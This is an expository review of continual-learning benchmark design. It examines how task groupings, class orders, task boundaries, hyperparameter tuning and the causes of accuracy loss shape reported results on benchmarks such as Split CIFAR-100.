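Designers usually group classes into tasks at random. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 belong to 20 families of five, such as five kinds of tree. A designer could keep each family in one task or scatter it across five, and a random shuffle gives a mixture of the two. The similarity of classes within a task might matter, but Korte and colleagues point out that the standard split does not specify it. Many studies also draw a new grouping for each run, so two papers that report results on Split CIFAR-100 may not have used the same tasks.

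Masana and colleagues used a whole dataset as each task, in the order flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions. With five stored images per class, most methods ended with similar results, and none clearly beat plain sequential training with the same stored images. Methods that correct recency bias, the tendency to predict the latest classes, had no clear advantage here, although they had done better than the rest on random splits of CIFAR-100.

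The most direct test of grouping comes from a different kind of data. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Paris – capital of – France". Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, trained a model to predict missing links in a graph with 272,115 training triples and 237 types of relation. They made four tasks in two ways:

- **By relation.** They ranked the relations by frequency and dealt them out to the four tasks in turn. Each task received about 59 relations, and all triples with the same relation stayed together.
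- **At random.** They shuffled the triples and cut them into four equal parts, so most relations appeared in several tasks.

They scored the model by how high it ranked the correct answer, and measured forgetting as how much that score fell between the end of training on a task and the end of the sequence.

| Forgetting (%), mean of five runs | Tasks by relation | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 12.62 | 2.81 |
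| EWC | 6.85 | 5.08 |

Plain sequential training forgot about 9.8 points more on the tasks made by relation than on the random tasks. This is unsurprising, since each random task is a small sample of the whole graph and the data barely change from one task to the next. The effect on EWC is more troubling for benchmark design. EWC nearly halved forgetting on the relation-based partition but almost doubled it on the random one. Jhajj and Lin emphasise that the gap between partitions is smaller with EWC, and take this as a sign that effective methods can cope with different ways of making tasks. But a researcher who had used only the random partition would have concluded that EWC makes forgetting worse. The experiment covers one dataset, one type of model and only four tasks.

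### Passes, announced boundaries and validation images

The designer also decides how many times the model may go through a task's data. Offline training allows many passes before the model moves on to the next task, such as 70 in *iCaRL* and 170 in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Online training allows only one. When benchmarks differ in the number of tasks, it matters whether the designer fixes the number of passes or the number of steps per task. A fixed number of passes keeps the total training on new images the same however many tasks there are. A fixed number of steps per task, like the 5,000 that van de Ven and colleagues used, doubles the total when the number of tasks doubles.

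Most split benchmarks mark task boundaries during training, and many methods rely on these markers. At each boundary, EWC estimates which weights mattered, LwF saves a copy of the model, and iCaRL chooses which images to store. None of these methods can run in its original form on a stream without marked boundaries.

Tuning a method's settings, such as the strength of EWC's penalty, on the test images would inflate its scores. Masana and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images of each class for validation, which leaves 4,500 training images and 500 validation images in a task of ten CIFAR-100 classes. During task 5, for example, they use only the validation images of task 5, because a real learner would no longer have the earlier data. This makes it hard to measure how well a setting protects old classes. BiC, a replay method that corrects recency bias, avoids this problem by reserving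 a tenth of its replay buffer for validation, but this leaves fewer images to train on.

### Stream, cut and learner

Korte and colleagues separate three things that a benchmark score combines. The stream is the ordered sequence of examples the model receives. The task cut is the set of boundaries dividing the stream into tasks. The learner is the model with its training method and whatever it has retained. A term such as "similarity" means something different at each level. Two images can resemble each other wherever the boundaries fall, but the similarity of two tasks depends on where the designer cut the stream, and their similarity as represented in the network also depends on its internal features.

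The way a dataset is divided into tasks can change the forgetting score even when the model stays the same. For example, a model might train once through a stream of four equal blocks of data, A to D, which all have the same labels, without using task boundaries. It scores 0.90 on each block just after training on it and 0.60 from the end of the next block onwards. If each block is a task, accuracy on A, B and C has dropped by 0.30 by the end, so forgetting is 0.30. If A and B form one task and C and D another, the model scores 0.60 on A and 0.90 on B at the first boundary, a mean of 0.75. At the end it scores 0.60 on both, so forgetting is 0.15. Final average accuracy is 0.675 in both cases. Forgetting is lower with two tasks because accuracy on A is not measured right after training on A, when it was 0.90.

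Korte and colleagues predict that if a learner's training does not use the task boundaries, moving them should not change its accuracy on each example, though it may change forgetting and transfer. With EWC, LwF and many replay methods, moving the boundaries also changes the training, so accuracy can change too. Accuracy can also change in plain sequential training if the model makes several passes over each task, because the boundaries then determine which examples it revisits together.

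Korte and colleagues ran their own experiment on a small artificial problem. A "teacher" network turned random inputs into target outputs, and its weights moved gradually along a fixed path. A "student" network learned to reproduce the outputs. They sampled 5, 10 or 50 tasks along the same path and divided 10,000 training examples equally among them, giving 2,000, 1,000 or 200 examples per task. The student made ten passes through each task in plain sequential training. After the last task, they measured its error on every task. They repeated the experiment with five different starting points for the student.

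With finer cuts, the student had larger errors on the parts of the path where the teacher differed most from its final state. It forgot less than with coarse cuts on the parts where the teacher was similar to its final state, even when those parts came much earlier in the sequence. Reversing the task order reversed the pattern.

However, the experiment changes the data as well as the position of the boundaries. The teacher is fixed within each task, so the student learns from five versions of the teacher in one condition and 50 in another. The results therefore combine the effect of finer boundaries with the effect of a more gradual change in the data. Separating the two effects requires real data that already exist as a stream.

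### One traffic stream, three cuts

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, used 40 weeks of such data, recorded at ten-minute intervals from a Czech internet provider's network traffic. A model had to predict the next value of one measurement, the average duration, from two days of measurements at each of 100 busy internet addresses. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is whole weeks plus two days, so that the weekdays line up across the three cuts. They used 80% of the data in each task for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model and the training budget were the same for all three cuts.

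The table gives their results for four methods. Error is the mean squared error times 1,000, averaged over tasks, and forgetting here is a rise in error. Lower is better for both, while higher is still better for backward transfer.

| Measure and method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, plain sequential | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Error, replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
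| Error, EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| Error, LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |
| Forgetting, plain sequential | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Forgetting, replay | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Forgetting, EWC | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Forgetting, LwF | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Backward transfer, plain sequential | 0.36 | 0.10 | −5.65 |
| Backward transfer, replay | 1.67 | 0.45 | −1.95 |
| Backward transfer, EWC | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
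| Backward transfer, LwF | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

With tasks of 9 or 30 days, there seems to be almost no forgetting, and plain sequential training does about as well as the other methods. With 44-day tasks, plain sequential training forgets a lot, and EWC and LwF do clearly better. EWC has the highest error of the four methods at 9 days and the lowest at 44, where it is only barely ahead of LwF. At all three task lengths, replay's error is never lower than that of plain sequential training, and LwF's is never higher.

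Comparing errors across columns is less reliable. Filat and colleagues divided the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data, so the scale of the errors depends on how the dataset is cut into tasks. This scaling probably does not explain the jump at 44 days, because a longer task is more likely to contain an extreme value, which would shrink its errors. The test data also differ, because each cut holds out a different 10%.

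#### A measure of boundary sensitivity

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a division into tasks before training any model, called boundary-profile sensitivity (BPS). It measures how much the character of a task sequence changes when its boundaries move slightly. The calculation has four parts.

First, they compute the distance between the data in each pair of neighbouring tasks. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The collection of these distances is the "plasticity profile", which describes how abruptly the data change. Second, they do the same for tasks further apart, which gives the "stability profile" and describes how far later data differ from earlier data. Third, they combine the differences between the profiles of two cuts, τ and σ, into one number:

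$$D(\tau,\sigma) = \sqrt{0.5\,D_{\text{plasticity}}^2 + 0.5\,D_{\text{stability}}^2}$$

Finally, they shift every boundary at random by up to one day, compute D between the original and shifted cuts, and average D over many shifts. A high average means that a small, arbitrary change in the boundaries produces a noticeably different benchmark.

BPS was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The order stayed the same when Filat and colleagues moved all the boundaries by two days and repeated the analysis. They conclude that short tasks make more fragile benchmarks. Part of the difference may follow from the design, since one day is 11% of a 9-day task but 2% of a 44-day task. For each task length, BPS varied among the 100 addresses by about as much as its average.

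More importantly, they did not retrain the four methods after shifting the boundaries, so there is no direct evidence that a high BPS goes with unstable scores. The profiles also did not correspond well to the differences in error between the three cuts. The 30-day and 44-day cuts were the most alike by the distance D, at 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the 9-day and 30-day cuts. Yet every method's error changed far more between 30 and 44 days than between 9 and 30.

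### How far a fixed split supports comparisons

Every benchmark has to divide its data somehow. The natural defence of an arbitrary split is that all methods are tested on the same one, so comparing them is fair even if their scores mean little.

There is good evidence that the ranking of methods changes little between similar splits. Zhou and colleagues compared 17 methods, and going from ten classes per task to five changed which method finished ahead in only five of the 136 pairs. Most of those five pairs were close to begin with. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* reports the same ranking of its methods under different class orders.

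Changing the size of the first task disrupts the ranking of methods much more. Magistri and colleagues ran ten methods on both splits of CIFAR-100, and 17 of the 45 pairs of methods changed order between the splits, though a few of the gaps are within noise. PODNet won on the large-first-task benchmarks in its own paper, but on the ten equal tasks of Zhou and colleagues it finished at 36.78%, behind iCaRL at 49.52% and even a plain replay buffer at 41.01%. The conclusions about EWC in the knowledge-graph and traffic experiments also depended on the split. In each of these cases, the new split changed how much the model still had to learn after the first task, or how much there was to forget. A ranking seems to carry over fairly reliably only between splits that keep both amounts roughly the same.

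The ranking of methods can change even when the split is fixed. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compared five methods on task-incremental versions of five datasets, including CIFAR-100, and found that the ranking depended strongly on how many network layers were trained. Masana and colleagues found that the ranking of four methods changed completely between network designs. iCaRL came first in networks without skip connections (links that let signals bypass some layers), and BiC came first in networks with them.

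Korte and colleagues conclude that comparing learners on a fixed benchmark reveals real differences between them, but that the result is "local to that benchmark". Anyone generalising from it would need to know every property in which the new setting differs, and most benchmarks leave some of those properties unstated.

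## Class order, repeated runs and tuning

Building Split CIFAR-100 starts with shuffling the list of classes. The shuffle determines both the grouping (which classes share a task) and the sequence (the order of the tasks). Researchers use "class order" for either. Reordering the same ten tasks changes only the sequence, whereas a new shuffle changes both.

The number of ways to place 100 classes in ten ordered tasks of ten is

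$$\frac{100!}{(10!)^{10}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{92}$$

Splitting 100 classes into ten ordered tasks of ten gives 100!/(10!)^10 possible sequences. The 100! counts the orders of the whole list of classes. Dividing by 10! once for each task removes the order of classes within it, which makes no difference because the model trains on them mixed together. Each grouping of classes into tasks accounts for 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these sequences, because the ten tasks can come in any order. Researchers usually run three to five sequences and report the mean and standard deviation of the results.

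### How far scores vary between orders

Six classes can be split into a sequence of three two-class tasks in only 90 ways, few enough to run them all. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran all 90 sequences with six classes from CIFAR-100. They compared the results with those from three commonly used random seeds, 0, 42 and 1993.

The table gives the average accuracy of five methods. Chance accuracy is 16.7%. L2P and RanPAC start from a pretrained model. L2P trains small extra inputs to the model, called prompts, and RanPAC compares an image's features with the average features of each class.

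| Accuracy (%) | Worst and best of all 90 orders | Worst and best of the three usual seeds | Worst and best of three chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50–39.00 | 26.17–27.50 | 12.50–28.17 |
| DER | 16.83–45.50 | 24.17–34.17 | 26.35–41.33 |
| iCaRL | 36.33–53.33 | 43.00–43.00 | 38.50–43.33 |
| L2P | 71.83–92.50 | 83.83–87.33 | 72.83–92.00 |
| RanPAC | 98.50–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |

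For every method except RanPAC, the best class order scored 17 to 29 points above the worst. EWC's worst case is better than DER's over the three usual seeds but worse over all 90 orders.

Lai and colleagues conclude that averaging a few random orders is unreliable. They calculate that estimating the mean to within ten points, with 95% confidence, takes about 20,000 runs for 100 classes. This is far too many, because their proof corrects for the number of possible orders. Estimating a single mean does not need that correction, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country. Without it, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives 185 runs for any number of classes, and fewer are enough if scores vary by only a few points. Three random orders therefore give a rough but fair estimate of the mean, but little information about the worst case, because three draws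 seldom include an extreme.

The last column of the table shows their alternative, which uses three class orders to look for the extremes deliberately. A pretrained text model measures how similar the class names are. The "hard" order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task and makes neighbouring tasks dissimilar. The "easy" order spreads similar classes across tasks and makes neighbouring tasks similar. The third order is random. The three runs came close to both extremes for L2P, but missed DER's worst score by almost ten points and EWC's best by almost eleven.

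Scores probably vary less between runs on full-size benchmarks, where each score averages over more classes. In *Class incremental learning with probability dampening and cascaded gated classifier*, Pomponi, Devoto and Scardapane (2024) regrouped the classes at random for each of five runs, because the division into tasks "can radically change the obtained results". Standard deviations reached about five points on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, but were mostly a point or less on CIFAR-100 split into ten.

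The overall score can stay nearly the same across class orders while the score on later classes varies widely. *SSUL* (2021) tested a method for image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, on 20 class orders. The model learned 15 classes first and then five more, one at a time. The overall score ranged from 67.3 to 71.5, but the score on the five later classes ranged from 29.7 to 61.4. The orders with the lowest and highest scores on later classes had overall scores of 69.1 and 69.6. Some of the variation on later classes arose because the last five classes differed between orders, and some classes are harder than others.

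### Changing only the sequence

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, changed only the order of the tasks. All the tasks were yes-or-no questions with one shared output. In the first experiment, the model classified striped patterns that differed in angle and stripe width. Swapping the last two of three tasks changed average forgetting by 0.11 and average accuracy by 0.06.

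Random starting weights contribute to any difference in forgetting between task sequences, so a control experiment with sets of six tasks compared the two effects. Repeating a sequence with a new seed changed forgetting by only 0.005 on average, and changing the sequence had a significantly larger effect.

They then treated each task as a point on a map, with dissimilar tasks far apart, so that a sequence is a path visiting every point once. The longest path caused the least forgetting, although they had expected the shortest to. For image tasks, they defined the distance from one task to the next as the curvature of the old task's error in the direction of the first training step on the new task. Forgetting was lower on the longest path than on the shortest by 0.098 on Split MNIST, 0.105 on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 on CIFAR-100. (The paper's text gives 0.011 for CIFAR-10, but the 0.105 in its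 table fits the other figures.) But the longest path was significantly better than a random sequence only on Split MNIST.

Order matters less for methods that hardly forget. *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning* (2019) tested such a method on 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. Average accuracy was 80.9% in the original order and roughly the same in three reshuffled orders.

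### How similarity and sequence affect forgetting

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for a simple model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each task i has a vector of correct weights, $w_i^*$, and two tasks are similar if their vectors are close. The model's error on a task is the squared distance between its own weights and the correct ones. It has p weights and trains on n examples per task, with n smaller than p, and r stands for 1 − n/p. If all the vectors have the same length, the only part of expected forgetting that depends on the sequence of T tasks is

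$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i<j} c_{i,j}\,\lVert w_i^*-w_j^*\rVert^2, \qquad c_{i,j}=\frac{n}{p}\left(r^{T-j}+r^{T-i}-r^{j-i}\right)$$

With four tasks and r = 0.5, $c_{1,2}$ is −0.0625 and $c_{3,4}$ is 0.5. A difference between the first two tasks therefore slightly reduces forgetting, while a difference between the last two increases it.

Suppose two of the four tasks are of kind A and two of kind B. Tasks of the same kind have identical vectors, and the vectors for A and B have length 1 and lie a distance of 1 apart. Without noise in the data, the formulas give these values:

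| Sequence | Mean error just after training on each task | Mean error at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.208 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.422 | 0.531 | 0.146 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.125 |

Lin and colleagues prove that alternating the two kinds of task minimises forgetting for sequences of four or six tasks. In this example, though, the final error is the same for every sequence. Alternation reduces forgetting only because the model does worse on each task to begin with, so its performance falls less afterwards. In their MNIST experiments with a neural network, an alternating sequence also produced the least forgetting.

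Task order affects the final error if some tasks are more unusual than others. In their formula, a task's distance from all the others has more weight the later the task comes, so the most unusual task should come first.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extended this kind of theory to tasks whose inputs also differ. They arrived at two rules for reducing the final error, which are that training should move from the least typical task to the most typical and that consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. Their example has five tasks in a chain, A to E, each most similar to the ones next to it. Of the 120 possible orders, A, B, C, D, E was one of the worst and A, E, C, D, B one of the best. The error of the worst order was about seven times that of the best.

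They also tested both rules on yes-or-no image tasks in the task-incremental scenario, using Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each rule gave higher accuracy than its reverse and than random sequences. Applying the rules requires seeing all the tasks in advance, which a model learning from a real stream cannot do.

The second rule seems to contradict Lai and colleagues, whose hard orders place dissimilar tasks next to each other, but the two studies used different setups. Li and Hiratani rearranged fixed tasks and told the model which task each image came from. Lai and colleagues also changed how classes were grouped into tasks, and their models had to choose among all the classes. Their 90 orders consist of 15 groupings in six sequences each, so the spread reflects both grouping and sequence.

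The way classes are grouped into tasks appears to affect forgetting. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) tested LwF on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, and found clearly more forgetting when similar classes shared a task than when classes were in alphabetical or random order.

### Ways of choosing an order

Each common way of choosing an order favours something different.

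| Order | What it favours |
|---|---|
| New random order for each run | No particular method; shows the typical score and its spread, but seldom the extremes |
| One fixed random order | Direct comparison between papers, and methods whose settings suit that order |
| Alphabetical | Easy reproduction; the grouping is accidental unless related classes have similar names |
| Semantic (similar classes together) | Methods that cope with large changes between tasks |
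| Easy to hard | Methods that protect early classes, which the model learns well |
| Chronological | Methods suited to the order in which the data really arrived; there is only one such order, so it gives no spread |

The habit of using a single fixed class order grew out of comparisons with iCaRL, in which researchers often reuse its random order, as Masana and colleagues note in their survey. Seed 1993 later became the usual choice, and the benchmark built from VGGSound, a collection of labelled video clips, also relies on one fixed seed. With a fixed order, the field risks gradually adapting its methods to that order. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) criticises researchers who instead each choose their own random order and then compare results across papers, since Korte and colleagues point out that a new order makes a different data stream.

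A designer can also build class orders around the mistakes a trained model makes. Masana, Twardowski and van de Weijer (2020), in *On Class Orderings for Incremental Learning*, recorded which classes a model confused with each other. They then used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds, to find the orders with the most and the least confusing tasks. The order significantly affected both the scores and the ranking of methods.

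### Tuning on the sequence that gives the score

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object to the usual way of choosing them, in which researchers try many values on one sequence of tasks, keep the best and report its score on the same sequence. Even if researchers tune on separate validation images, the settings may suit only those classes in that arrangement. According to Cha and Cho, most studies have tuned directly on the test images.

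They propose tuning on one dataset and scoring on another, with the same number of tasks and classes per task:

1. Divide the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves of 50.
2. On the first half, try 30 random combinations of settings, each on five class orders. Keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy.
3. Without changing the settings, train on five class orders of the second half and report the mean accuracy.

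In a harder version, the second dataset comes from a different source, such as ImageNet photographs after tuning on CIFAR-100. Tuning each method takes 150 training sequences per dataset and task split, and the whole study took about 5,000 sequences.

In the original papers, each newer method had improved on the earlier ones. Under the new protocol, DER beat three newer methods, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, in most tests, and iCaRL usually did worse than plain replay. Papers on successive prompt methods for pretrained models had reported gains of 7 to 10 points on a dataset of bird photographs, but these gains mostly disappeared, and in some tests an older prompt method beat a newer one. RanPAC often beat the newer EASE, but RanPAC's accuracy dropped sharply in several tests on a dataset unlike the one used for tuning.

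These results show that published rankings do not transfer reliably, but tuning may not be the only reason. The new tests also use different data with half as many classes. Thirty random combinations cover two settings much more thoroughly than six, which puts complicated methods at a disadvantage. Anyone using such a method in practice with a limited tuning budget would face the same problem.

When a model learns from a real stream, researchers cannot tune its hyperparameters on the whole sequence in advance, because the later tasks have not arrived. Semola, Hurtado and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios*, describe two extremes. Tuning only on the first task takes little compute, while tuning again for every task multiplies the compute by the number of tasks. As a compromise, they propose searching all the settings on the first few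 tasks, working out which ones affect the score most, and afterwards adjusting only those.

### What a paper must state

A random seed is not enough to reproduce a class order. The same seed gives the same order only if the other group uses the same shuffling function and numbers the classes in the same way. *Hessian Aware Low-Rank Perturbation for Order-Robust Continual Learning* (2023) avoids this problem for the sequence by printing all five of its task orders, such as 1, 7, 4, 5, 2, 0, 8, 6, 9, 3. These numbers refer to tasks, so readers also need to know which classes each task contains. For another group to repeat an experiment, the paper should give:

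- the names of the classes in each task and the sequence of tasks, for every run;
- what changed between runs: the grouping, the sequence, or only the starting weights and the order of the images;
- the score of every method on every order, so that readers can compare methods order by order;
- the data and class orders used for tuning, the range of values for each setting, and the number of combinations tried.

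## Class-incremental learning: telling apart classes never trained together

In a class-incremental benchmark, a network may learn apples in the first task and pears in the seventh. It must then tell an apple from a pear, although it has never trained on full sets of both at once.

The formal definition, as Zhou and colleagues give it in their survey, starts from a series of training sets $D_1, \dots, D_T$, one per task. The labels in $D_t$ come from a set $Y_t$, and no label belongs to two sets. While training on task t, the model can use only $D_t$ and, if the benchmark allows one, a replay buffer. After task t it must provide a single function

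$$f: X \to Y_1 \cup Y_2 \cup \dots \cup Y_t$$

The test images carry no task number.

### Within-task prediction and task identification

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split this problem into two parts. Within-task prediction is choosing the right class from those in the image's own task. Task identification is working out which task the image comes from.

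The split follows from the definition. Let c be a class in task k. Since c belongs to no other task, "x is of class c" describes the same event as "x comes from task k and is of class c". The standard rule for the probability of two events together then gives

$$P(c \mid x) = P(k \mid x) \times P(c \mid x, k)$$

The second factor is the question that a task-incremental benchmark asks, so class-incremental learning adds task identification to it.

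Suppose a model picks the right class for 95% of images when given the task number, and identifies the right task for 50% of images. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, its class-incremental accuracy is 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5%. If they are related, it can be anywhere from 45% to 50%. Perfect within-task prediction would raise the 47.5% only to 50%, whereas identifying the task for 60% of images would raise it to 57%.

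The same split applies to the training loss. Networks usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer. The logarithm turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum. In the example, a model that gave the right task a probability of 0.50 and the right class within it 0.95 would have a loss of 0.693 + 0.051 = 0.744. Kim and colleagues prove that the class-incremental loss is low if both parts are low, and cannot be low if either part is high.

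They also connect task identification to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model trained on. If each task had a detector that accepted all of its own images and no others, the detector that accepted an image would identify its task. To test this, they used HAT, a method that masks the weights important to earlier tasks and so forgets almost nothing. They compared it with a version that replaces HAT's ordinary training on each task with CSI, a strong detection technique. Neither version stores images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, with the ratio of the two accuracies added.

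| Method and number of tasks | Accuracy with task number (%) | Accuracy without it (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, 10 tasks | 84.0 | 41.1 | 0.49 |
| HAT with CSI, 10 tasks | 92.0 | 63.3 | 0.69 |
| HAT, 20 tasks | 85.0 | 25.6 | 0.30 |
| HAT with CSI, 20 tasks | 94.3 | 54.6 | 0.58 |

The ratio is the share of images classified correctly with the task number that are still classified correctly without it. With ten tasks, CSI raised class-incremental accuracy by 22 points, and better within-task prediction alone would explain only about four of them. When the number of tasks rose from 10 to 20, HAT's within-task accuracy stayed almost unchanged, but its class-incremental accuracy fell by more than a third.

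The theorems describe a finished model and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, give no guidance on training one. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that an ordinary detector is not the best tool for identifying tasks, because it does not use the replay buffer or the other tasks the model has learned. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) similarly warns that building a separate detector for each task isolates the tasks from one another.

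### Why plain sequential training scores about 1/T

During the last task, no training image carries an old label. Every update therefore pushes the scores of old classes down, and the network soon assigns every image to the latest task. If the T tasks are of equal size, only 1/T of the test images come from that task, so

$$\text{Average accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{T} \times \text{accuracy on the last task}$$

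The measured scores fit this formula. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes. Plain sequential training scored 18.74%, about what a network would get with 94% accuracy on the last task and 0% on the other four. Its 7.71% on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks corresponds to 77% on the last ten classes and 0% on the rest.

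### Four causes of lost accuracy

A replay buffer raises accuracy well above 1/T but usually leaves it far below the accuracy of joint training. Four causes contribute to this gap, and researchers have designed experiments that nearly isolate each one.

#### The features drift

Training on new classes changes the feature extractor, so old images produce features the output layer did not learn to interpret. To measure this damage separately from errors in the output layer, Mittal, Galesso and Brox froze the feature extractor after the last task and fitted a new output layer on all the data (*Essentials for Class Incremental Learning*). They then calculated how far this network fell short of a jointly trained one.

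On CIFAR-100, with a first task followed by five more, the shortfall was 9.04 points after 100 training passes on the first task and 10.00 points after 500. Longer training overfitted the network to the first classes, which gave it features less useful later. Heavy data augmentation, which alters training images at random, cut the shortfall to 6.73 points. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised it to 16.01. These figures include both features the network never learned and features it lost, so drift alone accounts for less than the full shortfall.

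#### The output layer favours recent classes

*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured recency bias by counting how often a network mistook older classes for the newest ones. The experiment split CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes and allowed 2,000 stored images. After the last task, the network misclassified 314 of the 2,000 test images from the newest classes and 5,360 of the 8,000 from older ones. In 4,027 (75%) of the errors on older classes, it chose one of the 20 newest classes.

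Distillation did not help with this. It reduced the number of old images that the network confused with other old classes from 1,333 to 1,012, but raised the number that the network assigned to new classes to 4,314. The distillation penalty compares only the outputs for old classes, so it increases little when the network mistakes an old image for a new class.

The output layer has one vector of weights per class, and a class's score is the product of that vector with the image's features. Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors all had about the same length after the first task. After each later task, the vectors of the newest classes were much longer, which tends to raise their scores. They attribute this mainly to class imbalance: by the last task, the buffer held 25 images of each old class, compared with 500 training images of each new one. Their correction multiplies every new vector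 by

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of old-class vectors}}{\text{mean length of new-class vectors}}$$

and leaves the rest of the trained network alone. With distillation, this raised final accuracy from 42.9% to 59.2%, compared with 70.1% for joint training. Without distillation, it raised accuracy from 43.3% to 50.8%. Distillation had preserved distinctions among the old classes, but they improved the score only after the correction.

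*Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced BiC, tested the output layer more directly. On the same kind of split, freezing the features and retraining only the output layer on all the images, old and new, raised accuracy from 40.34% to 60.93%, so about 20 points of the lost accuracy came from the output layer. BiC has only the stored images of old classes, so it replaces each new-class score o with αo + β and fits α and β on a small balanced validation set. This reached 56.69%, recovering about four fifths of those 20 points. The retrained model's 60.93% is still about nine points below the 70.1% that Zhao and colleagues report for joint training, a gap close to the shortfall in features that Mittal and colleagues measured.

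The correction needs validation images of old classes, which a method without a buffer does not have. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) addresses this case and finds that average scores also differ among the older tasks, so each task needs its own correction.

#### Old and new classes are never contrasted

A network learns features that separate the classes it is currently trained on. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give the example of a first task with white cats and black cats and a second with white dogs and black dogs. Colour is enough to solve each task, so neither requires the network to learn the difference between a cat and a dog.

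They also use four data points to show that protecting old weights cannot solve this. Each input has two numbers, and each class has a vector of two weights. Task 1 contains the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which belong to classes 0 and 1, and training gives these classes the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both vectors then stay fixed. Task 2 contains (0, −2) and (−3, −2), which belong to classes 2 and 3, and training separates them with the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The full scores are as follows.

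| Point | True class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0 and 1 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 0 |

The classifier gets all four points right with the task number and all four wrong without it, although the weights from task 1 never changed. A four-way classifier would be correct if each class's vector pointed towards its own data point, but finding a correct classifier requires comparing points from both tasks.

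Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, measured how much this contrast helps in a real network. They trained two versions of a replay method on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. The loss in the first version compared each image with all the classes so far, while the loss in the second compared it only with the classes of its own task, so the feature extractor was not directly trained to tell tasks apart. After each task, they froze the features in both versions and trained the output layer on equal numbers of images from every class, which largely removed recency bias.

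| Stored images per class | Features trained across tasks (%) | Features trained within tasks only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 40.55 | 34.8 |
| All | 66.8 | 56.6 |

With all past images available, training across tasks added about 10 points, or about 15 with 20 tasks. With a buffer of 20 images per class, the gain was roughly half as large in both cases. Most of the gap between storing 20 images per class and storing all of them did not come from cross-task training, since the version without it still improved by 22 points when it had all the images. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that the extra images let the tasks improve each other's features.

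They also propose cumulative forgetting, a measure that the growing list of classes does not distort. It tests the model on the first k tasks together and restricts its answers to the classes of those tasks. With 20 stored images per class, the usual measure gave 28.8 points of forgetting and the cumulative one 0.4. With two images per class, the figures were 81.6 and 4.0. They conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of the decline. The low cumulative figures need some caution because a model that starts with low accuracy on the first k tasks together has little to lose.

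#### The buffer is small

A small buffer causes recency bias because new images outnumber old ones, and it lowers accuracy even after that bias is corrected. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) ran replay with BiC's correction on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Accuracy was 42.46% with 500 stored images, 48.97% with 1,000 and 54.68% with 2,000. The table from Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues shows the same pattern, and that training across tasks brought no benefit with only five images per class.

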